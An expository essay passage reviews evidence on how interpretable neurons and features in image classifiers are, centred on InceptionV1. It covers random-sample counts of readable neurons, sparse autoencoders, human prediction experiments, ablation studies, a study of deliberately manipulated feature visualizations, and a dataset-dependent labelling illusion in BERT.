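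The most useful count comes from a random sample in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). The researchers searched for combinations of labelled concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched where a neuron fired. They then read the formulas, each up to ten concepts long, for 128 neurons drawn at random from an image classifier. They judged that 69% of these neurons had learned a meaningful combination (95% interval 60% to 76%) and that 31% were polysemantic. But a ten-concept formula leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and the researchers themselves decided which formulas made sense.

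That study considered only the strongest firings of each neuron. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activity into ranges, from the weakest firings to the strongest, and looked for a separate formula for each range. They report that some of this activity is unspecialised, and describe a pattern they call progressive specialization. They also warn that relying on the strongest firings alone can lead researchers to label a layer uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower levels of activity, or the reverse.

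The curve neuron 3b:379 was less specific when it fired weakly, but that doesn't make it unreadable. Any count of readable neurons therefore depends partly on how much weight their weak firings get. None of these figures is a random-sample estimate for InceptionV1 as a whole, but together with the team's own comments on the network's deepest layers, they make it very likely that the published neurons were more readable than the typical one. The evidence doesn't show that they were a readable minority, at least in the early layers, where most of the neurons people have examined can be given a plausible description.

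### Patterns too intricate to be accidents

The team never hid the less attractive neurons. Besides the 2017 appendix and the Microscope, it built an interactive version of the early-vision survey, which it explicitly offered to readers concerned about cherry-picking. Readers can click on any neuron and see its weights to the 50 neurons it is most strongly connected to in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects concealment, and it made Casper's comparison possible. But readers who want to know how many neurons are readable still have to count them themselves.

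In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn offer a more ambitious defence, which accepts that researchers pick their examples. They argue that a picture can contain so much structure that it has to reflect something real in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. They call this the signal of structure and describe it as an informal counterpart of statistical significance. Their main example is Robert Hooke, who saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. His drawings would show something real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn argue that the pattern in the weights between the curve detectors in InceptionV1 is also too complex to be noise, though people can disagree about how to interpret it.

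A rough calculation shows that this defence depends on how many patterns would count as an arc. Suppose the weights between two neurons form a 5 by 5 grid and a coin flip decides the sign of each weight. Any particular pattern of signs then has a one in $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) chance of appearing. The chance that it appears at least once among the 122,880 pairs of neurons between mixed3a and mixed3b is about 0.4%. But a researcher hoping to find an arc would accept many patterns. If a thousand qualified, about four pairs would show an arc by chance, so a single arc would prove very little.

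The curve family avoids this difficulty because we can predict from each neuron's response to drawn curves which way its arc should turn, and the arcs do turn with the preferred angle across the family. Even if each match had a one in a hundred chance of occurring by accident, ten independent matches would have a chance of one in $10^{20}$. Neighbouring weights tend to resemble each other, which makes smooth shapes more common, but this correction is far too small to make it plausible that the curve circuit is an accident.

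Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must not come from somewhere else. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced a network's answer, often look intricate because the photograph is intricate, so the detail may reveal little about the network. The same caution seems right for feature visualization, where the constraints that keep out static account for some of the final image's smoothness. Weights are less prone to this problem. Olah and Jermyn also grant that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

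The argument succeeds for the claim that *Curve Detectors* set out to defend, that such neurons exist, however many others the team passed over. For the same reason, it cannot show how common they are. Hooke's drawing of cork establishes that cork has cells, but finding out what fraction of all materials have cells would require examining a great many of them. *Zoom In* needs a similarly broad sample to support its claim about the typical neuron or direction.

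Olah and Jermyn would probably object to demands for a count. They compare some papers in interpretability and neighbouring areas to "cargo-cult science", because the researchers carefully measure something without first checking that it tracks the property they care about. As a warning, they describe a training method of their own whose summary figures looked promising until someone inspected the individual features. The counts above give them some support, since the share of good neurons runs from 3% to 69% depending on the network and the definition. Still, a claim about the typical neuron needs a figure, and disagreement over how to measure frequency is a reason to state the definition along with it.

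### Looking for features instead of neurons

All of these counts take the neuron as the unit. If superposition is common, this is a mistake, because many neurons will look like mixtures even when every feature is clear. The selection complaint would then be right about neurons but would not apply to features. To find out whether the features are clear, researchers need a way to recover them from the mixtures. The most widely used method is the sparse autoencoder.

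A sparse autoencoder approximates each list of a layer's activations $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_i$, one for each feature:

$$\hat x = b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i).$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, and the training procedure learns the directions $d_i$, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$. There are several times as many features as neurons, so without some further constraint the autoencoder could reproduce the activations in countless uninformative ways. The usual training objective therefore has two parts:

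$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared error is small when the reconstruction is close to the original. The penalty on the total strength of the active features is small when few are active. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Take a layer with only two neurons, and suppose that a car always makes both of them fire at strength 3. One way to describe this is to use two features, one for each neuron, each at strength 3. Another is to use a single feature whose direction lies halfway between them, at strength 4.24. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 6 for the two features and 4.24 for the single one, so training favours the single "car" feature, although no neuron stands for cars. (This assumes that all directions have the same length. Otherwise the autoencoder could cheat by using longer directions and smaller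 strengths.)

Gorton trained autoencoders on the five layers of the early-vision survey, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The survey had not categorised neuron 44 in conv2d1. The autoencoder split its activity into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabors, all of which fit families already in the survey. A neuron in mixed3b that responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Gorton looked at photographs from ten bands of activity for each feature to avoid being misled by the strongest examples.

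The double-curve neurons were a harder case. Gorton's autoencoder split one of them mainly into three features, two that each detected a single curve and one that still detected both. Because the remaining double-curve feature might have been a failure of the method, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty. The double-curve feature weakened each time, and the single-curve features strengthened, as expected if the neuron was a mixture of two single-curve features. The extra curve detectors Gorton found respond to angles for which the layer has no dedicated neuron, so counting only neurons would miss them.

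Gorton presented these findings as examples and said they seemed representative of a general trend, but did not try to show this systematically. In the two largest layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, the autoencoders covered only one of each layer's parallel branches. The results therefore show that some apparently unreadable neurons are made of readable parts, but not what share of them are.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since applied a variant of the same method to the deeper layers mixed4a to mixed4e. The variant keeps the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. Bozoukov found features for animals facing left and animals facing right in mixed4b and traced both to an animal-face feature in mixed4c. That feature led to features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in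 mixed4d. Bozoukov also reports that Gorton found interpretable features in mixed5b, the layer of the nonsensical collages. This is encouraging for the circuits programme, because it suggests that the deepest neurons are hard to read but not meaningless. But Bozoukov too gave examples rather than a full classification, and the synthetic images for these layers were often too abstract to interpret without photographs.

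Autoencoders create their own counting problem, because the researcher chooses the number of features and some of them may never fire. Bozoukov cites a language-model autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were ever active. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to vision transformers and holds that an explanation should not only be readable but also be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise changes to the model's behaviour. Even if a few features met that standard, it would still be unclear how many others could, or whether any of them are more useful to an engineer than simpler tools.

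Fel and colleagues argue that the number of features can be an artefact of the method. For curves, a standard sparse autoencoder fills most of the gaps between the neurons but uses a separate feature for each range of angles, while their method covers all the angles with a single block. They tested this on artificial data, which they built by adding together a few simple shapes such as lines, circles and spheres, so they knew the right answer. Their three block versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape. A standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, because it broke the shapes into fragments. The block method had an advantage because the artificial data match its assumptions. On DINOv3, a recent vision model, they found that the average block used between two and four dimensions, even when they allowed it sixteen, which suggests that curves are not a special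 case.

If they are right, the share of features that are readable has no fixed denominator. The ten curve neurons could count as ten readable features, as several dozen under one autoencoder, or as one under another, although the network is the same. The share of a layer's activity that the readable features account for, similar to the 55% that Cammarata's labels gave for one neuron, would be a more stable measure, because splitting a feature into fragments does not change how much of the activity it explains. Gorton and Bozoukov do not report that share for InceptionV1.

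## Experiments with human readers

In most of the counts above, the researchers themselves decided which neurons were readable. From 2020, a group based at the University of Tübingen instead tested whether people who had looked at pictures of what excites a neuron could predict its response to a new image, as they should be able to if the pictures explain the neuron. The group chose most of its neurons at random, which avoided the criticism that it had tested only the appealing ones.

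### The forced-choice test

In a forced-choice test, a person has to pick one of two options, so guessing scores 50%. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used one to test pictures of neurons in InceptionV1. One side of the screen showed nine images that excite a neuron strongly, and the other showed nine that drive its total strongly negative. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme. The person clicked the one they thought would excite the neuron, and did not have to say what the neuron detects.

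In some trials the reference images were ImageNet photographs, and in others they were feature visualizations made with the circuits team's 2017 method. The researchers included the photographs as a simple baseline that the synthetic images should beat.

The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 neurons. The researchers drew 36 of the neurons at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of the nine layers from mixed3a to mixed5b. They picked the other nine because they looked interpretable, mostly from the appendix to the 2017 article. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no experience with such networks, and 80 neurons drawn at random from five of the layers.

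With synthetic images, participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials. With photographs they reached 92%, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images they were close to chance. The group later repeated the comparison online with 260 paid workers and nine of the neurons, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

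| Experiment | People | Neurons | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | 10 | 45 | 92% | 82% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 23 | 80 | 91% | 72% |
| Online repeat by Zimmermann and colleagues | 260 | 9 | 84% | 65% |

Photographs won every time. The score for synthetic images is also much less stable, so the 82% that people usually quote is the most favourable of the three figures. (The second experiment's figures are for trials with nine images on each side. With a single exciting image and nothing else, participants scored 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image.)

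The random draw allows a direct check of the selection complaint. People did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons than on the random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for either kind of image. Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking was a minor problem. This gives the circuits team some support, but the comparison had only nine hand-picked neurons and ten people. The average with photographs was also already 92%, which left little room for well-chosen neurons to do better.

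The sample of neurons was also not quite random, because it drew equally from each layer although mixed5b has four times as many neurons as mixed3a. If neurons in deeper layers were harder for people, this would overstate people's accuracy on the network as a whole. But accuracy was fairly high in most layers, which is surprising given that the circuits team had called the pictures in mixed5b mostly nonsensical. People can evidently match a new photograph to a set of pictures that they would struggle to describe.

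Hendrycks and Hiscott reprint a figure from this study to illustrate their point that feature visualizations look strange when they are not cherry-picked. Participants differed widely over how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting. But participants still picked the right photograph far more often than chance, so a strange-looking image can be informative. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants answered correctly, and did not know how they had done it.

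### What a score of 82% means

Suppose that in every trial a person either recognises the neuron's pattern and answers correctly, or recognises nothing and guesses. Let $a$ be their accuracy and $g$ the score they would get by guessing. The share of trials in which they recognised the pattern is then

$$k=\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

With $g$ at 50%, an accuracy of 82% means that people recognised the pattern in 64% of trials, and 92% means 84%.

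The 64% is an average over neurons, and very different networks could produce it. People might recognise the pattern about two times in three for every neuron, or they might get 64% of the neurons right every time and have no idea about the rest. The average describes a typical neuron only in the first case. The real data lie between the two. In the 2021 online study, which used a harder task, people scored near the average on many neurons, very well on a few, and clearly below chance on one.

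There is also reason to doubt that $g$ is 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the forced-choice test but replaced the images that excite a neuron most with images from the exact middle of its range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. They kept the images that excite it least. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and 53.6% on a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination. A person who sees that one photograph resembles the images that excite the neuron least can pick the other one without knowing what excites it.

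Nobody has published this control for InceptionV1. If its baseline were also 60%, the 82% accuracy with synthetic images would mean that people recognised the pattern in 55% of trials, and the 92% accuracy with photographs would mean that they did so in 80%. The photographs would still have helped people a good deal, and the synthetic images noticeably less.

The choice of test photographs inflates the scores much more. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible because they wanted an upper limit on how helpful the pictures could be. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also tried a harder version. They began with similarly easy pairs, in which the exciting test photograph ranked between about 181st and 200th for that neuron among all the ImageNet training images. They then repeated the test on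 two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, with test photographs from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activity. Such a photograph still excites the neuron more than 99% of images do, but it ranks only around 12,000th out of 1.2 million.

This modest change sharply reduced accuracy. People dropped almost to chance with synthetic references. They did better with photographs, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers moved to the 95th and 85th percentiles. A neuron that people found easy in the first version was not reliably easy in the harder ones.

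Test pairs from far down the activation range may be unfair to a selective neuron. The curve neuron 3b:379 fires in only about 11% of cases, so an image at the 85th percentile may not make it fire. People would then be trying to predict differences that the rest of the network never receives. This defence does not apply at the 99th percentile, where accuracy had already collapsed. The researchers also checked whether the harder photographs reflected a separate kind of behaviour that the reference images did not show, but the neurons' activity tapered off smoothly, with no second peak.

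A better objection is to how these studies rank images. They use a neuron's average over all 784 positions in its grid, taken before negative totals become zero. For 3b:379, that total averages about −200. If a photograph contains one perfect curve that drives the neuron to +150 at a single position, the average rises by only 350/784, or about 0.45. Neighbouring positions would respond a little too, but a photograph full of mediocre curves could easily rank higher. The circuits team wanted to know what makes the neuron fire at a particular place, and the average measures something somewhat different.

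Even so, these results count against trying to understand a neuron by looking at its strongest examples. People usually learn to recognise the kind of image that activates the neuron most strongly, but they learn little about the images that activate it less. Those weaker activations make up most of the neuron's firings, which is why the study of 3b:379 sampled images from every level of activity.

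### Photographs against synthetic images

The circuits team made synthetic images, even though photographs were available, because things occur together in photographs. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, and nobody can tell from them whether the eyes or the snout made it fire. A synthetic image should isolate the cause, as the team had argued for the curve detectors.

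Zimmermann and colleagues based their 2021 experiment on the claim that someone who knows what causes a neuron to fire should be able to predict what happens when part of the image is hidden. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, each with a square covering about 16% of the picture, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. They placed the square where it reduced the neuron's activity most in one copy and where it reduced it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more.

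The test covered 18 neurons from InceptionV1, drawn at random from two branches in each of nine layers. Each of 250 online workers saw one of five kinds of reference image:

- synthetic images
- photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most
- no reference images at all

Workers who saw no reference images scored 60%, because some squares obviously cover the main subject of the photograph. Workers scored 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with the three other kinds of picture. All the pictures therefore helped a little, and the synthetic ones helped no more than the others. If 60% is the right baseline, the synthetic images helped people know the answer instead of guessing in about one trial in six.

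The researchers worried that the workers might not have been trying, so two researchers who had designed the task took it themselves. They scored between 1 and 6 points higher than the workers. Simple rules that don't use the neuron also came close to the human scores. Choosing the copy whose main object was less covered scored 63%, as did choosing the copy where the square hid the less varied part of the picture.

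Because a plain square has a fixed size and shape and may cover several things at once, a person could have a correct idea of the cause and still be unable to tell the copies apart. People did better when the two squares had very different effects on the neuron. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people and two experts did no better with synthetic images than with photographs in a task designed to reward the use of causal information, but not that synthetic images contain no such information.

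Based on the first Tübingen study, Casper asked why researchers should not simply use photographs. The usual reply is that the circuits team never meant anyone to choose between photographs and synthetic images. This fairly describes the team's practice, since the 2017 article presents the two side by side and the team checked one against the other, as with the supposed dog-head neuron. But in the 2021 experiment, people given five photographs and four synthetic images together did no better than with either kind alone. Experts who spend days on a neuron may still get more out of the combination than people who spend several seconds on a trial.

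The team's second reply is that a feature visualization was never meant to describe a neuron completely. In the early-vision survey, Olah and colleagues compared it to a variable name in a computer program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something a reader can remember. A variable name can be useful without revealing everything the variable does, so a test of prediction is a harsh way to judge it.

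Programmers, though, know that a name can mislead, and they check it against the code. In circuit analysis, the code is the weights between neurons that already have names, and the team assigned most of those names partly by looking at these pictures. It had plenty of other evidence for the curve detectors. But many neurons in the survey received only a few minutes of attention, and the name may be most of what is known about them. The experiments give reason to treat such names as guesses.

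Later methods may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO, a newer way of making synthetic images, with 174 online participants and the covered-square task from 2021. Participants who saw MACO's images were significantly more likely to choose correctly than those who saw images made by the 2017 method. However, the neurons came from the networks' output layers, where training has assigned each one a category such as a breed of dog. Those are the neurons that least need explaining. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the standard settings for feature visualization, which researchers had tuned mainly on InceptionV1, did not carry over to other networks, and had to search for new ones neuron by neuron. InceptionV1 is therefore close to the best case for the older method, and that is where it lost to photographs. (Researchers have separately shown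 that someone can manipulate such images so that they mislead.)

### Are larger and newer networks easier to read?

In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Olah gives reasons for optimism about understanding larger networks. One is that large models may become easier to understand in some ways. He had recently helped to study CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and had found unusually abstract neurons near its final layer. One responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana". There is also a theoretical reason for this hope, since a larger network has more neurons and so might not need to store several features in each.

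Zimmermann and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with the forced-choice method. They compared nine image networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a 2022 network with 89 million. Two of the nine had trained on 400 million captioned images. For each network they chose 84 neurons, picking a random layer and then a random neuron within it, and collected answers from 30 people per neuron. After they discarded the responses of careless workers, 76,000 remained.

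No network was easier to read than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The most recent designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. The networks classified images with roughly 60% to 85% accuracy, but this accuracy did not predict how readable their neurons were. With synthetic references, the more accurate networks may even have been harder to read. The researchers designed the study to detect a gap of about ten points between two networks, so it could have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

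For the average neuron, then, the evidence went against Olah's expectation, but it fits his observation about CLIP better. In the two networks trained on captioned images, neurons in later layers were easier to read than neurons in early ones. This was hardly true of their counterparts trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers suggest that training on very large collections helps the later layers at the expense of the early ones. Olah had found his abstract neurons in the late layers, and he claimed only that large models might get easier to read in some ways.

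The control experiment by Colin and colleagues complicates all these comparisons because it shows that the guessing baseline differs between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and a vision transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted the baselines and ranked the transformer higher, at 27 points above its baseline against 23 for ResNet-50. But the ranking depends on the correction used. By the formula above, people recognised the pattern in about 57% of trials for both networks, so it seems safer to conclude that the test cannot separate them.

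A defender of circuits could object that the 2023 study tested neurons, when the real units may be features spread across several neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed otherwise. Colin and colleagues dropped that assumption in their main study, and the newer models still did worse. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. Two were trained the older way, on labelled categories, and four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data without such labels and then used for many purposes. The 377 participants whose answers counted saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature fired. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to fire, or described it in words.

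On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the labelled model of matching size scored 86 and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. The ranking from the written descriptions was much the same. Models scored higher when their features concentrated more tightly on small regions, although a correlation across six models is fragile. Performance at classifying or segmenting images did not predict the score. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, was one of the most readable foundation models.

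The researchers chose the three features that mattered most for the model's answer on each of 559 photographs, rather than sampling features at random. This yielded between 500 and 1,300 features per model. The results therefore describe the features a model relies on, which are probably the more interesting ones for a safety engineer, but they don't measure what share of all features people can read.

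Participants' confidence was a poor guide, since DINOv2 inspired the most confidence of the six models but came last on the clicking task. This casts doubt on studies that only ask people whether a feature makes sense. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did this with 16 students without specialist knowledge, who spent about two hours each answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Recruiting outsiders removes the researchers' own bias, but outsiders can still be confident and wrong. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a better test, asking people to predict how strongly a feature would fire on parts of new images. But it covered only two features, for leafless branches and for bodies of water, which the researchers had selected from among the most active. Even with only two features, the test took the 21 initial participants 25 minutes on average.

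Time and money limit all these experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of the roughly 7,000 neurons they counted in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Some of them have since built an automatic score to replace the human subjects.

None of these experiments tested a circuit. Participants saw pictures of what one neuron or feature responds to, but never the weights, which three of the seven arguments for the curve detectors relied on. A comparable experiment on circuits would show one group the car detector's connections to detectors for windows above and wheels below, show another group only photographs that excite the car detector, and ask both groups to predict how it will respond if the connection to the wheel detector is cut. This would be close to the circuits team's own standard, that someone who understands a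 circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

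## Tests that could overturn a hand-made account

The most direct test of whether a circuit works as its discoverers think is to edit its weights and see whether they predicted the effect. Olah and colleagues set this standard for their own work in *Zoom In*.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Some predictions of this kind cannot fail, so they are no evidence for the labels. Suppose the wheel detector fires at strength 40 and a weight of 0.5 connects it to the car detector. Cutting the connection lowers the car detector's total input by 20, which a person could work out without knowing that either neuron has anything to do with cars. Predictions about images are more useful because they could turn out to be wrong. If the team read the circuit correctly, the cut should weaken the car detector's response to a car seen from the side and hardly change its response to a car whose wheels are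 hidden.

The most elaborate circuit in the essay would allow a sharper test. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other at each step. The pathways then join in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this arrangement, because a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. If their account is right, setting the inhibiting weights to zero should make the left-facing neurons less selective for direction and make the final neurons respond more strongly to an image that combines both directions. Olah and colleagues promised a later article that would test the theory by editing the weights.

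For the curve circuit, the team made a much larger edit by replacing the natural neurons with handwritten ones. Even a successful replacement supports only statements about the circuit, which Olah and colleagues acknowledged are much smaller in scope than statements about the whole network. A neuron could detect curves exactly as described and still make little difference to the network's answers.

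### Do networks rely on their readable neurons?

To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers often use ablation, which means switching the neuron off and measuring the damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, and ResNet-50. They wanted to know whether the neurons that respond to a single category are the important ones. Their measure of class selectivity was

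$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average activity on the category that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that treats every category alike and 1 for a neuron that fires for only one.

A neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage ablating it caused. The correlation was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the 11-layer network, where more selective neurons tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or the images that excite a neuron most, may mislead researchers.

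This objection to the curve detectors is weaker than it appears, because a curve detector is not class-selective. Most categories contain some curves, so its average activity might be 12 on clocks and 10 on everything else, which gives an index of 2/22, or 0.09. Morcos and colleagues also found that nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, as one would expect if those layers rely mostly on general-purpose detectors for edges and curves. They noted that they had not measured selectivity for features.

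Overall accuracy can hide the damage that removing a neuron does to individual categories. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off a neuron that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one category lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points.

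When researchers erase a neuron from a network that sorts images into 365 categories, the worst-hit category will look bad partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's axes at random and erasing the resulting directions, each of which mixes many neurons. Erasing single neurons did more damage to particular categories than erasing these directions. This supports the circuits team's practice of starting with neurons, at least in AlexNet and ResNet-18, the networks tested.

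Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, asked how many neurons a network needs to recognize one category. They used VGG-16, another convolutional network, trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each category, they ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training photographs. They then removed groups of neurons and tested the network on new photographs. Removing the four that mattered most for "ski resort" cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. According to their automatic labels, those four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing the top 20.

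| Neurons left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | All 365 categories (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other categories followed the same pattern. Removing each category's top 20 neurons left average accuracy at 53.0%, close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues also found that neurons important to many categories matched labelled concepts more closely than neurons important to one category or none. This is good evidence that a classifier's answers depend on neurons that people can name. However, these neurons are in the last convolutional layer, much closer to the classifier's answer than curve detectors are.

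In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that researchers too often stop at showing that a kind of neuron exists. They developed a stronger hypothesis about curve neurons that experiments could test. If a network needs individual curve neurons, switching them off should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and switching off the more selective ones should reduce it more. If the network relies more on curve information spread across neurons, erasing a direction that combines several of them should reduce accuracy more than erasing any single neuron.

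Gorton later found curve features in InceptionV1 that have no neuron of their own. A researcher who switched off the ten known curve detectors and saw little damage could not conclude that the network ignores curves, because these extra features might make up for the loss. Single-neuron ablation is generally weaker evidence when other features can do the same job.

Leavitt and Morcos tried to get round this by changing how a network learns instead of damaging it afterwards. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks largely did without it and sometimes performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that such neurons do matter early in training. Neither result shows that InceptionV1 doesn't use its class-selective neurons, because a network that could have learned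 a different solution still uses the one it learned.

### Pictures that show the wrong thing

Labels based on feature visualization can be wrong because the method can fail. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes networks built so that their feature visualizations misrepresent what their neurons do. One example uses two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualization, which is easy because the optimisation starts from noise and its images never look like photographs. A new neuron copies the feather neuron when the classifier detects a photograph and the doughnut neuron otherwise. It therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut.

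The trick worked for the whole last layer at once and reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a further change, Geirhos and colleagues could make a visualization show the Mona Lisa. In ResNet-50, they made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in one layer look nearly the same without changing the accuracy. Synthetic images excite neurons far more than photographs do, so they could add a component that activates only at extreme strengths.

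An auditor who trusted feature visualizations could not catch a company that wanted to hide something. But nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 when the circuits team studied it. Circuit analysis partly depends on these pictures too, but someone who traced the weights would notice the trick, because conspicuously large weights connect the fake feather neuron to a doughnut detector and a photograph classifier earlier in the network.

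Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared how a category's feature visualization and photographs of that category activate each layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category. The score was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthetic "cat" resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of aeroplanes.

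Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. This undermines labels for deep neurons when the labels rest mainly on such pictures. It is weaker evidence against the curve detectors, because the check covered only the output neurons, whose images pass through the entire network. The curve neurons are a few layers from the pixels, and the researchers who described them also traced what made one of them fire on real photographs.

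Geirhos and colleagues also proved that this weakness is unavoidable if feature visualizations are the only evidence. Suppose someone knows which images excite a neuron most and least, and how strongly it responds to each. For any rule that predicts the neuron's other responses from this information, there is a neural network with the same two extremes on which the rule's largest error is at least half the neuron's range. Always guessing the midpoint of the range does no worse. The theorem fails only for very restricted functions, such as a straight line in one variable. It is a worst-case result, and trained neurons are evidently easier to predict, since the Tübingen volunteers usually beat chance. But it explains why the curve study had to go beyond the strongest examples and measure responses to drawn curves at many angles. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations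 to explore and other methods to confirm.

### Labels that change with the data

Real examples can also mislead researchers about what a neuron detects. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they described events on particular dates, and in novels they showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have found a convincing label that did not fit the other two.

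Bolukbasi and colleagues randomly sampled 25 BERT neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that activated a neuron most, 82% of the equivalent sets for random directions, and only 14% of sets picked at random. They attribute these results to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences, and to each dataset occupying its own region.

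Someone who labels an image neuron from its top ImageNet photographs could be misled by the choice of dataset, since about a tenth of ImageNet's categories are dogs. A neuron that responds to a certain texture might look like a dog detector there and like something else in a collection of street scenes. The curve detectors are much safer from this error because the team also tested them on computer-drawn curves, which don't depend on any photograph collection. Zhou and colleagues' rotation test is also evidence that the apparent meanings of neurons in image classifiers are not entirely illusory, since removing neurons did more specific damage than removing random directions.

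Checking a neuron's label on a second dataset takes little work. Bau and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect aeroplanes in a network trained only to classify places, without aeroplane labels. They then ran the network on ImageNet, whose images and categories were new to it. A threshold on the neuron's activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%).

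### Working circuits in random weights

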